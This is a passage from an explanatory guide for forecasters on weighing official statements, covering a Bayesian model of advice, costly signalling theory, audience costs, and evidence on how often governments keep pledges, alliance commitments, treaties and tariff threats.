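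speaker's total reward = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

The listener gets R_L(a) from action a, the speaker gets R_S(a), and λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about itself.

The speaker then chooses what to say by imagining how a trusting listener would react. The better the expected result of a statement, the more likely the speaker is to make it:

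probability of a statement ∝ exp(β × expected total reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the speaker picks the best option. At β = 0 the speaker chooses what to say at random, and at high β it almost always says whatever serves it best.

Finally, a vigilant listener estimates how probable the statement would have been for each possible value of R_L, then uses Bayes' rule to combine those probabilities with prior beliefs about both rewards and about λ. In Oktar and colleagues' simulations, where the two rewards are unrelated, a listener who is sure that λ = 0 learns nothing from the statement.

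The same calculation works for a ministry. Suppose an energy ministry advises a town to accept a waste plant. Accepting is worth 1 to the town if the plant is a good deal and 0 if it's a bad one, and refusing is worth 0.5. The ministry has either no stake in the plant or a stake worth 1, and gets nothing if the town refuses. With β set at 5, and a ministry that expects the town to follow its advice, the results are:

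| Benevolence λ | Ministry's stake | Chance it advises "accept" if the deal is good | Chance if the deal is bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 95% | 27% | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 62% | 38% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 99% | 97% | 1.02 |

The stake halves the value of a benevolent ministry's advice and makes a selfish ministry's advice worthless, because it gives the town another explanation for the advice, which makes the advice weaker evidence about the deal. Without a stake, a selfish ministry's advice is still only slightly informative, because the ministry has little reason to care whether it is right.

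The model also shows why statements against interest carry weight. When the benevolent ministry with a stake advises the town to refuse, the ratio is about 15 in favour of a bad deal, compared with 3.5 in favour of a good deal when it advises the town to accept. For the selfish ministry the figure is 2.7.

A large stake is not a reason for distrust when the speaker's interests match the listener's. If the ministry's reward were the same as the town's in every outcome, the ratio would be about 12 whatever the value of λ. A software company is in a similar position when it urges customers to install a free security update, because attacks on its customers would damage its own business. But when it urges them to buy the premium version, it gains from the sale whether or not they need it.

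When a statement contains no advice, the forecaster also has to work out what the speaker hoped the audience would do. Russia's denials in early 2022, for example, could have encouraged Ukraine and its allies to delay their preparations.

### Do people reason this way?

Oktar and colleagues first tested the model on 77 American adults recruited online. Participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card. They then learned that the person would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, and rated the card on a seven-point scale. Larger bonuses lowered the ratings, and participants put more trust in recommenders who seemed more altruistic. The bonuses had less effect when the recommender seemed altruistic, as the model predicts.

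*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger, preregistered experiments. In one, 626 people judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine, again with four kinds of adviser and four sizes of incentive. The model's average predictions for the 16 combinations correlated with people's average answers at 0.96 for the card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the medicine. The correlation with individuals' answers averaged 0.60.

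Those results don't show that people's reasoning was as elaborate as the model, because a simple rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence, explained just as much of the variation (about 32%). The other experiment, with 555 people, therefore used cases where the adviser and the listener gained together. For instance, they split the card's referral bonus, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. In these cases, people trusted advice more when the incentive was larger. The model's correlation was 0.96 in all three settings, while the simple rule's was negative, between −0.21 and −0.59.

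This is good evidence that people don't automatically distrust anyone with something to gain, but weaker evidence that they can spot shared interests for themselves, because the instructions explained how the rewards were linked and the researchers excluded 83 people who didn't understand the link. The researchers also tuned several of the model's settings to the participants' answers, which helps explain the very high correlations. All the participants were Americans judging short imaginary cases, which is very different from reading a ministry's press release.

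### When the speaker is an institution

In both Crawford and Sobel's game and the vigilance model, a single speaker knows the truth and has one set of goals. But a ministry's statement may pass through specialists who know the facts, lawyers who want to avoid liability, and a minister who wants to win an election. The spokesman who reads it out may believe something that colleagues know to be false. A forecaster should ask who decided on the wording and what that person gains, and allow for the possibility that nobody involved knew the truth.

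The bias and λ also have to be guessed. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe Morgan and Stocken's version of Crawford and Sobel's game, in which the receiver doesn't know the sender's bias. An unbiased sender can still reveal low values exactly, but not high ones. A sender with an upward bias would rather not report low values.

When λ is uncertain, using its average is a mistake. Suppose the town thinks the energy ministry, which has a stake in the plant, is equally likely to have a λ of 0.8 or 0.2. The ministry then has a 97% chance of recommending the plant if the deal is good (the average of 95% and 99%) and a 62% chance if it's bad (the average of 27% and 97%), a ratio of about 1.6. Using the midpoint, λ = 0.5, gives about 1.3. If the town began by thinking the deal equally likely to be good or bad, the recommendation also raises the chance that the ministry is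 the selfish type from 50% to about 62%, because a selfish ministry recommends the plant almost every time.

Prejudice can also easily affect guesses about λ. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* suggests that political opponents can hear the same testimony and disagree because each side assumes that the other's sources are selfish. A forecaster who sets λ at zero for all hostile governments will learn from their advice only where their interests are linked to the listener's, as they are over the location of a fire. It's safer to judge λ separately for each subject, try a high and a low value, and see how much the forecast changes. If it changes a lot, it's worth checking the speaker's record on similar statements before choosing a value.

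## Ask what the statement costs if it is false

A selfish energy ministry can recommend a bad waste plant to a town because it loses nothing if its advice is bad. If it had to compensate the town whenever a plant it recommended lost money, it would recommend fewer bad ones, and its advice would be better evidence. After working out what a speaker wants, a forecaster should ask what the speaker would lose if the statement were false, and whether an honest speaker would lose less.

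### Why the cost must fall unequally

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) models this problem with job applicants. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. It can see their education, which in this model adds nothing to their productivity. Reaching education level y costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2. The employer pays 2 to applicants who reach a required level y\* and 1 to everyone else.

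less productive applicants don't bother if y\* > 1

more productive applicants qualify if y\*/2 < 1, so y\* < 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If the employer asked for 0.8, everyone would qualify, and at 2.5 nobody would, so it would learn nothing in either case.

An employer would also learn nothing from education if it cost more and less productive workers the same, because both groups would then make the same choice. Likewise, a lavish launch for a climate plan is no better evidence than a cheap one, because it costs the same whether or not its backers intend to carry out the plan.

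### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applied this reasoning to governments and distinguished two ways of making a threat or promise costly. A leader can sink costs by taking on an expense immediately, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by arranging to face a penalty only if they back down. The usual example of tying hands is a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for breaking.

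Suppose a government threatens to close its border unless a neighbour drops a tariff. It does not intend to close the border, but it would gain 10 if the neighbour believed the threat and dropped the tariff. There is a 40% chance that the neighbour will keep the tariff, in which case the government will back down and suffer a penalty P.

expected gain from bluffing = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × P

The expected gain from bluffing is zero when P is 15, so a penalty of 14 would not deter the government, even though it is larger than the prize. The penalty needed depends heavily on the chance of exposure. It would have to exceed 90 if the neighbour would call the bluff only 10% of the time, but only 2.5 if the neighbour would do so 80% of the time. A severe punishment for lying is therefore a poor reason to believe a statement if nobody is likely to discover the lie.

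If the government had to sink a cost instead, it would bear that cost whether or not the neighbour gave way, so any cost above 6 would deter the bluff. But a sincere government would bear the cost too, whereas it would avoid a penalty for backing down by following through. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands with such a penalty, although this creates a greater risk of war.

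The two methods also differ in how they affect what the speaker does after the statement. A sunk cost has already been incurred by the deadline, so it shows how much the speaker cared but gives no new reason to act. The speaker can still avoid a penalty for backing down by carrying out the threat. The border example assumes that closing the border would harm the government more than any of these penalties. If the harm were only 12, a government facing a penalty of 14 would close the border once the neighbour refused, even if it had been bluffing when it made the threat.

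Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal, and Fearon calls it a puzzle that real cases do not always follow this logic. This may be because outsiders rarely know how much a bluffer stands to gain. Suppose that the gains of insincere governments are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the chance of exposure stays at 40%, and every sincere government makes the threat.

| Penalty for backing down | Insincere governments that still bluff | Likelihood ratio of the threat |
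|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 50% | 2 |
| 54 | 10% | 10 |

A moderate penalty barely improves the evidence. The ratio becomes large only when the penalty deters nearly everyone who doesn't mean it.

### Two more kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the speaker incurs the cost and in whether following through changes it. Quek calls the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs. The table shows how each of the four mechanisms might support a promise to defend an ally.

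| Mechanism | When the speaker pays | Does following through change the bill? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the time of the signal | No | Building a base in the ally's country |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a speaker who backs down pays | Pledging in public to fight, at the risk of losing office |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Guarding and maintaining the base every year |
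| Reducible costs | At the time of the signal | Yes, the speaker recovers some of the cost | Buying ammunition that the defence would need anyway |

Installment costs can be large. Quek estimates that maintaining the weapons at one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. But the speaker may stop paying, so a ten-year spending plan is weaker evidence than the same sum already spent. A plan is more believable if cancelling it would be expensive, as dismantling a nuclear base would be.

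Reducible costs come from preparing for a promised action in ways that make it less expensive or harmful to carry out. A finance minister who sets up cash payments for poor households before cutting a fuel subsidy has already spent some of the money the cut requires, and most of it would be wasted if the cut never came. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation didn't help the United States win a war, but it reduced the losses a war would bring. Quek also mentions a Soviet military intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. It was one of the main reports that reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, just before he proposed a peaceful settlement. He also learned at about the same time that American forces had moved to a higher state of alert, so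 the effect of the hospital report alone is unclear.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but also makes war more attractive to the government that mobilises by raising its chance of winning. In a model that includes both effects, governments still sometimes bluff. Two governments can also build up their forces to impress each other until both prefer to fight. A forecaster watching a build-up, like the one around Ukraine in early 2022, should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of war somewhat, even if the troops may be there only to frighten the other side.

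A government that sends no costly signal may still be strong and willing to act. Slantchev shows in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong state may hide its strength during negotiations to keep the advantage of surprise if war comes.

### How people react to costly threats

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

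| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, a low cost made the threat no more believable than one with no cost. This may be because, as Fearon had suggested, a half-hearted signal shows that the sender isn't willing to bear the cost of a stronger one. High sunk costs and tied hands clearly made the threat more believable. High installment costs did so only in comparison with low ones, and even that difference was marginal. Reducible costs made the threat more believable at both levels, perhaps because participants could easily see why X would want its money back.

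Comparisons within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The threat that costs nothing is the same under all four headings, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore changed ratings by more than a point, as much as most of the costs did.

These ratings show what people find convincing, which may differ from what is good evidence. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, participants played a bargaining game for money. Players given stronger reasons to fight were more likely to pay for a costly signal, so the signal was informative. But opponents gave way equally often whether or not they saw the signal. A forecaster who had used it would have predicted better than the players did.

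### What moved the White House over Berlin

Researchers can rarely see how governments react to each other's signals, because the relevant records stay secret for decades. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used declassified records from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and Khrushchev twice demanded that the United States, Britain and France accept new terms for the city or risk losing access to it. The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, and that October Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

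Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents of three kinds:

- 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats, as a record of what Soviet officials said in private
- 10,715 translations of public statements and broadcasts, from an American monitoring service
- 3,726 White House papers, which show what American officials thought

Katagiri and Min split the documents into passages of about 300 words and labelled 1,909 of them by hand. For Soviet statements, the label recorded whether the passage showed willingness to use force over Berlin, including by closing off access to the city. For White House papers, it recorded whether officials saw such willingness. A statistical model learned from the words in these examples and labelled the other 35,000 or so passages. To count hostile acts, Katagiri and Min also read 1,601 *New York Times* articles. They found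 91 such acts, 81 of which involved stopping or detaining military convoys or transports. The others included the building of the Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests.

They then measured how the number of White House documents expressing alarm, which averaged about 2.5 a week, changed with each kind of signal. The table gives the estimated increase from one additional signal, as a percentage of that average. The ranges cover estimates with and without adjustments for elections, other disputes and the change of president.

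| One additional signal | Immediate increase | Long-term increase |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private threat from a senior official | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat from a senior official | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

The figures for public threats are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The theory of tied hands would suggest the reverse, since a speaker can be punished for backing down from a public threat but mostly not from a private one. Katagiri and Min attribute the result to noise. Soviet leaders spoke in public to their own citizens, their allies and several Western governments at once, so their public statements varied more in how threatening they were. The variance of the model's scores was 0.029 for senior officials' public statements and 0.019 for their private ones. The private messages were more consistent with one another, but not necessarily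 more honest.

The study measures what American policymakers believed. It can't show whether they were right, and its table can't supply likelihood ratios, because both would require knowing which threats the Soviet leadership meant. Khrushchev's first ultimatum, in November 1958, gave the allies six months to leave West Berlin, and he withdrew it before the deadline. An official who doubted it would have been closer to the truth than one who believed it.

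The comparison between acts and words is also flawed, because stopping a convoy to Berlin was both a hostile signal and a small instance of what Washington feared. Officials would have written about it whether or not they learned anything from it about Soviet plans. Katagiri and Min also assume that when Soviet threats and White House alarm rose in the same week, the threats helped to cause the alarm. They got broadly similar results when they compared each week's alarm with the previous week's signals, which makes the assumption more plausible.

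Governments can misread dramatic acts too. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on alert around the world to show resolve to Moscow. According to Katagiri and Min, many Soviet leaders thought the purpose was to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

### Do leaders pay for backing down?

The theory of tied hands depends on audience costs, the penalties that voters, allies or others impose on a leader who makes a public commitment and then backs down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of these costs, using experiments inside opinion surveys. People disapproved of leaders who made a threat and then retreated, and disapproved more the further the leader had escalated.

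Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each. They found audience costs in all seven countries, though the average effect was about half the size of the original.

Historians and political scientists have trouble finding the same effect in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence that leaders had incurred audience costs. Quek cites a similar study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power crises and found it hard to identify any in which audience costs mattered much.

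Defenders of the theory reply that the historical record is a biased sample. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* explains that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for an empty threat will avoid making one. The empty threats in the record therefore come mostly from leaders who expected to get away with them. This is a good reason not to conclude that audience costs are zero, but it doesn't show that they are large.

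The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Wolf, a scholar of international relations, notes that Americans largely approved when President Obama dropped his "red line" over Syria's chemical weapons. Wolf also argues that audience costs helped bring down Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert's government after it failed to carry out its threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But Israelis may have been punishing the government for how the war went, and might have done so even if it had made no threats.

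Voters often care more about the policy than about whether a leader keeps a promise. Chaudoin (2012) told survey respondents that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little, and the broken commitment affected only people with no opinion on trade. A promise to do something unpopular may therefore do little to constrain a leader, because many voters will be glad to see it broken.

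Even a real penalty may be too small to matter. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the political damage from going to war. If a president would lose five points of approval by retreating and eight by fighting an unpopular war, the president has a political reason to retreat. The other side would then be right to doubt the threat, even though voters would punish the president for backing down, as Tomz found.

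Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders rarely tie their hands when they commit to war. They fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they keep a way out and prefer to sink costs instead. Reiter reports that every alliance treaty signed since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. Reiter finds no clear violations of these treaties, but this is weak evidence that allies will fight, because the treaties usually permit them to stay out. Reiter accepts that leaders sometimes tie their hands a little, typically by adding a verbal statement that narrows the treaty's loopholes. Reiter does not extend the argument to areas where the risks of inflexibility are lower.

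The surveys and the historical record are compatible if leaders know that voters dislike broken threats and so avoid making threats they can't back out of. In that case, a forecaster should give extra weight to the rare commitment that specifies an act, a trigger and a date, especially if voters want the leader to keep it. A vague warning deserves little extra weight, no matter how publicly a leader delivers it.

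### A checklist of costs

A forecaster, or an AI model reading the documents on a forecaster's behalf, can look for four kinds of cost behind a statement.

| Cost | What makes it strong evidence | How a speaker can fake or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | The speaker has already paid, for something of little use unless the statement is true | Announce old money as new, buy what it wanted anyway, cancel later payments or resell the goods |
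| Law passed | The law is in force, sets a deadline and a penalty, and lets courts or outsiders enforce it | Write in broad exceptions, leave enforcement without staff, or repeal the law |
| Inspectors admitted | They choose the sites, arrive at short notice and can come back | Show only prepared sites, move the evidence beforehand, or expel the inspectors later |
| Options given up | Restoring the option would take years or need someone else's consent | Give up something obsolete, keep a hidden substitute, or retain an exit clause |

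When a government or company says it has backed a statement with spending or inspections, that claim is itself an official statement, and a forecaster should check it in the same way. A budget line shows that a government plans to spend money, whereas a signed contract or a half-finished building shows that it has begun to. A government that says inspectors are welcome risks nothing until they arrive. The penalty for a false statement can also come from outside, as when the law makes a company liable for what it tells investors.

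When a statement exposes the speaker to a loss or risk, the forecaster should ask how many insincere speakers would have accepted it. Suppose a government says that it has stopped making a banned chemical and invites inspectors to its only known factory. If 90% of governments that had really stopped would do this, and so would 60% of those that had moved production elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If the inspectors may visit any site in the country at a day's notice, perhaps 70% of the honest governments would agree, since some would want to protect unrelated secrets, but only 7% of the dishonest ones would, which raises the ratio to 10. These figures are invented, but they show that the conditions of an inspection can matter more than whether one takes place.

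A step that can be reversed is stronger evidence about the near future than about later years. If a parliament has passed a law ending a fuel subsidy on 1 June and would need three months to restore it, the law is strong evidence in April that the subsidy will end on time. It is much weaker evidence that the subsidy will still be gone in two years, after an election and perhaps a rise in the price of oil.

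## Check how often governments do what they say

A government may fail to follow through even after passing a law or spending money to back its words. To estimate how likely that is, a forecaster can look up the follow-through rate, the share of statements of a given kind that speakers later carried out. Published rates for governments range from 0% to 100%. Some of that range reflects real differences between kinds of statement, but much of it comes from how researchers chose their cases and what they counted as keeping a promise.

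### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) examined 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns in 12 democracies. Parties that went on to govern kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%, at least partly. The published version of the study, extended to more than 20,000 pledges, also challenges the view that parties are promise breakers. Many people hold that view. In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises.

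The 59% figure covers only pledges that someone could later test. The words "we support" counted as a pledge if the party clearly backed a specific action, but "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not count. The figure also includes partly kept pledges. For example, a party that promised to cut a tax from 20% to 15% but got it down only to 17.5% would have partly kept its pledge.

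How often a party keeps its pledges depends very much on whether it governs alone or in a coalition. British governments, all single-party majorities, at least partly kept 86% of their pledges. Sweden's single-party minority governments kept 87%, and its majority coalition kept 68%. After allowing for other differences, the odds of keeping a pledge were about a third as high for a party in a majority coalition as for a party governing alone with a majority. If the party governing alone had an 80% chance of keeping a pledge, the party in the coalition would have about a 58% chance.

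Pledges to preserve existing policy are also easier to keep. Governing parties kept 671 of 755 (89%). Without them, the overall share of pledges kept falls to 56%.

The study leaves out governments that lasted less than a year, so its rate of kept promises is probably too high for a forecaster who doesn't know whether a new coalition will survive. Lower levels of government may also keep fewer of their promises. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* finds that parties governing Quebec keep a smaller share than Canada's federal parties, partly because Quebec shares money and powers with the federal government.

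Researchers disagreed more about what counted as a pledge than about whether a party had kept it. When nine researchers read part of the same Canadian manifesto, the average agreement between pairs on what was a pledge was 74%. For 40 pledges from eight countries, pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the party had kept the pledge fully, partly or not at all. But they all worked from evidence that a specialist on the country had collected, so the test couldn't detect anything the specialist had missed.

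Some of these policies would have gone ahead without the promise. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that stayed out of government were at least partly fulfilled. Governments adopt popular ideas from their opponents, and some proposals are so uncontroversial that any government would enact them. A 59% follow-through rate therefore doesn't show how much a pledge raises the chance that a policy will happen. To estimate that, a forecaster also needs to know how often governments adopt similar policies without promising them.

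General distrust of politicians is a poor guide to how often governments keep their promises. Thomson and colleagues report that most citizens are sceptical about pledges in general but can often judge accurately whether a party kept a specific one.

### Alliance promises

Early studies found that states joined their allies in war about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many alliance treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many don't require members to fight at all. When they counted only the cases in which a treaty's conditions applied, the rate for 1816 to 1944 was 74.5%.

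Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the same approach but extended the count to 2003, and the rate fell to 50%. For defence pacts, which are promises to help an ally under attack, the rate was 41%. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) splits their defence pact data by period. Its percentages imply that allies honoured about 36 of 59 commitments before 1945 (61%) but only 6 of 43 afterwards (14%).

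*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the most recent estimate, which is higher: allies kept their promises about two-thirds of the time over two hundred years. The paper also reports a lower rate after 1945, particularly for alliances with many members, but traces this to a few closely related cases. When one war triggers a treaty with a dozen members, a single political decision can appear in the data as a dozen broken promises.

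The record of the United States shows how much the results depend on how researchers code each case. By Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, it has not honoured any defence commitment since 1945. Storm finds that this result rests on only five tests of those commitments. Two come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, which were both American allies, so the United States could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys but did not join the fighting. The escorts did not count as taking part in a war because a state had to contribute at least 1,000 troops or lose at least 100 in battle.

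Most American treaties with a single ally require only that each side "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution. Storm questions whether this wording obliges either side to use force, so an ally could stay out of a war without clearly breaking the treaty. A forecast of whether an ally will send troops should start from the lower rates, but those rates overstate the chance that it will violate the treaty's terms.

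The alliances tested in war are also an unusual sample, because an enemy is more likely to attack a country if it doubts that the country's allies will help. Suppose there are 80 solid alliances, whose members would help 90% of the time, and 20 shaky ones, whose members would help 30% of the time. If enemies attack 5% of the solid alliances and half of the shaky ones, they test 4 solid and 10 shaky alliances. On average, allies help in 6.6 of those 14 cases, or 47%, although they would have helped in 78% of cases if enemies had attacked every alliance.

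Both figures are correct, but they apply to different situations. If an attack has already happened, 47% is the better starting point, because the attack itself suggests that the alliance was shaky. If nobody has attacked, 78% is the better estimate of whether the ally would help. The true gap between the two rates may be large, since wars tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Nieman and Gibler also find that allies are more likely to abandon their commitments in dangerous surroundings, and that democracies are no more reliable than other states in similar surroundings.

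### Treaties that ask for little

States keep most of their treaty obligations, and in the 1990s some scholars concluded that treaties worked well without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, objected that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as the size of the change it requires. If most treaties are shallow, a high compliance rate is very weak evidence that states would comply with a deep one.

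Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets for limiting greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Those 36 exclude the United States, which never ratified the protocol, and Canada, which was far above its limit and withdrew in 2011. Several former communist countries could comply without any climate policy because their targets were based on their emissions around 1990, before their heavy industry collapsed. Nine of the 36 emitted more than their limits and complied by buying credits from elsewhere, so the compliance rate is 75% if credits don't count.

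A treaty can help a forecaster even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes research on Article VIII of the IMF's treaty, under which states agree not to restrict certain currency payments. Simmons found that the states that complied were mainly those for which it was easy. Von Stein then modelled the decision to sign and found that signing did little to constrain states beyond the factors that had led them to sign. Signing therefore identifies states likely to keep their payments open, but it gives little reassurance that they will do so if a currency crisis later makes compliance painful.

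As with education in Spence's model, this sorting works only if joining costs enough to put off unreliable states but not reliable ones.

Governments often risk little by joining human rights treaties, because few of the treaties have strong enforcement. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. Violations were common among countries that had ratified the treaties, and these countries sometimes had worse records than their other characteristics would predict. Hathaway suggested that governments could win praise for ratifying without changing much.

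Simmons (2009) replied in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that an average across all countries hides where treaties work. Stable democracies have less to improve, and citizens of stable dictatorships have little chance to use the treaty against the government. Simmons found the clearest benefits in countries between these extremes, where courts and activists could use the government's own commitment to pressure it.

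Fariss (2014) argued that human rights monitors look harder and apply stricter standards than they did in the 1980s, so a government can improve its conduct and keep the same score. After Fariss adjusted for this, countries that had ratified the UN convention against torture tended to have better records. A forecaster can't get a single rate of compliance from this debate, but should give ratification more weight where a country's courts are independent and campaigners can work freely.

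### Summit commitments and partial credit

Leaders of the G7 and G20, two groups of large economies, publish long lists of commitments after each summit. Researchers at the University of Toronto select the ones they consider most important and score each member at 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. They then convert the average into a percentage:

compliance = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100%

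Over the years the G7's compliance scores have averaged about 75% and the G20's about 70%. These scores give half credit for partial compliance, so they can be higher than the share of commitments that members fully kept. A score of 70% could mean that members fully kept 70% of their commitments and ignored the rest, or that they fully kept 40% and partly kept 60%. A forecaster who needs the chance of full compliance should look up the individual scores.

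Thomson and colleagues' 59% has the same weakness, since it combines full and partial fulfilment. Forecasting questions usually have a strict condition, such as a law being in force by a certain date, so a rate that includes partial fulfilment will tend to make the forecast too high.

### Tariff threats

Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and 25 January 2026. He followed through on about a quarter, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026). He had withdrawn or not yet imposed another 43%, and the remaining third or so fell in between.

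Tariffs still rose sharply. According to York and Kraschel's *IEEPA Tariffs Are Down from April Threats*, the tariffs that Trump announced in April 2025 under an emergency powers law would, as first proposed, have added 23.2 percentage points to the average American tariff rate. By 17 November, the ones in force added 10.8 points, or 47% of the threatened amount. Someone who used "one in four" to predict the overall increase would have guessed far too low.

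The answer changes again if the question is how much money was collected. The average tariff rate set in law was 25.7% in December 2025, compared with roughly 4% after Trump's first-term increases. But Smith (2026) reports in *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates* that importers paid less than half the announced rates over the year.

The size of a threat also affects how likely it is to be carried out. Bloomberg's analysts found that Trump tended to retreat from his most dramatic threats, such as those that would have sharply raised the overall tariff rate or endangered the trade truce with China. A forecaster should therefore start with a probability above one quarter for a modest threat and below one quarter for an extreme one.

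When Trump set an exact date, it was weaker evidence that he would act than it might have been from another speaker. On 25 September 2025 he announced a 100% tariff on branded medicines from 1 October, exempting companies that were building American factories. PBS's *These Trump tariff threats never materialized in 2025* lists it among the year's unfulfilled threats. The White House also missed target dates for good news, such as trade deals. Its adviser Peter Navarro said that "ninety deals in ninety days" were possible, but the Council on Foreign Relations counted two at the end of that period.

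A withdrawn threat isn't necessarily a bluff. CSIS's *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction* argues that Trump usually makes threats to gain leverage and doesn't necessarily intend to carry them out. If the other country gives way, he doesn't need to follow through. As with China's warnings over Taiwan, we can't tell from a count of threats carried out how many of the rest worked.

The result also depends on when the count stops. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, so a count that ended that month would have recorded many fulfilled threats as reversed. By July the administration had replaced, or planned to replace, most of those tariffs under other laws at close to the original rates (Froman 2026, *Trump's New Tariffs*).

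### Official growth figures

A report of a past fact has no follow-through rate because the speaker hasn't promised to do anything. Checking how often such reports are accurate requires a measure that the government doesn't control. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite measurements of how bright countries are at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office can't alter the images.

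Martínez compared official output with night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. In simplified form, the model is

reported growth = (a + c × autocracy) × growth in light

Here a is the reported growth that accompanies each 1% increase in light in the freest countries, and c is how much that reported growth rises with each step towards autocracy on a scale of political freedom. The full model also accounts for permanent differences between countries and changes that affected every country in the same year. If all governments were equally honest and light followed the economy in the same way everywhere, c would be zero.

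Autocracies reported more growth than democracies did for the same increase in night-time light, and Martínez estimated that they overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%. After ten years, the official figures would make the economy look about 14% larger than it was.

Martínez tested many innocent reasons why light might follow growth differently in autocracies, such as different industries, and none fully explained the gap. The gap appeared only once countries had become too rich for the World Bank's grants and cheapest loans. This is stronger evidence of manipulation, because until then a government could lose money by reporting too much growth.

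The 35% is an average, so subtracting it from every autocracy's figures would introduce new errors. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) also used night-time light to weight Chinese economic indicators, and concluded that China's official figures may have understated its recent growth. A forecaster should lower an autocracy's reported growth somewhat, allow for a wider range of error, and look for independent data.

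### When governments do more than they say

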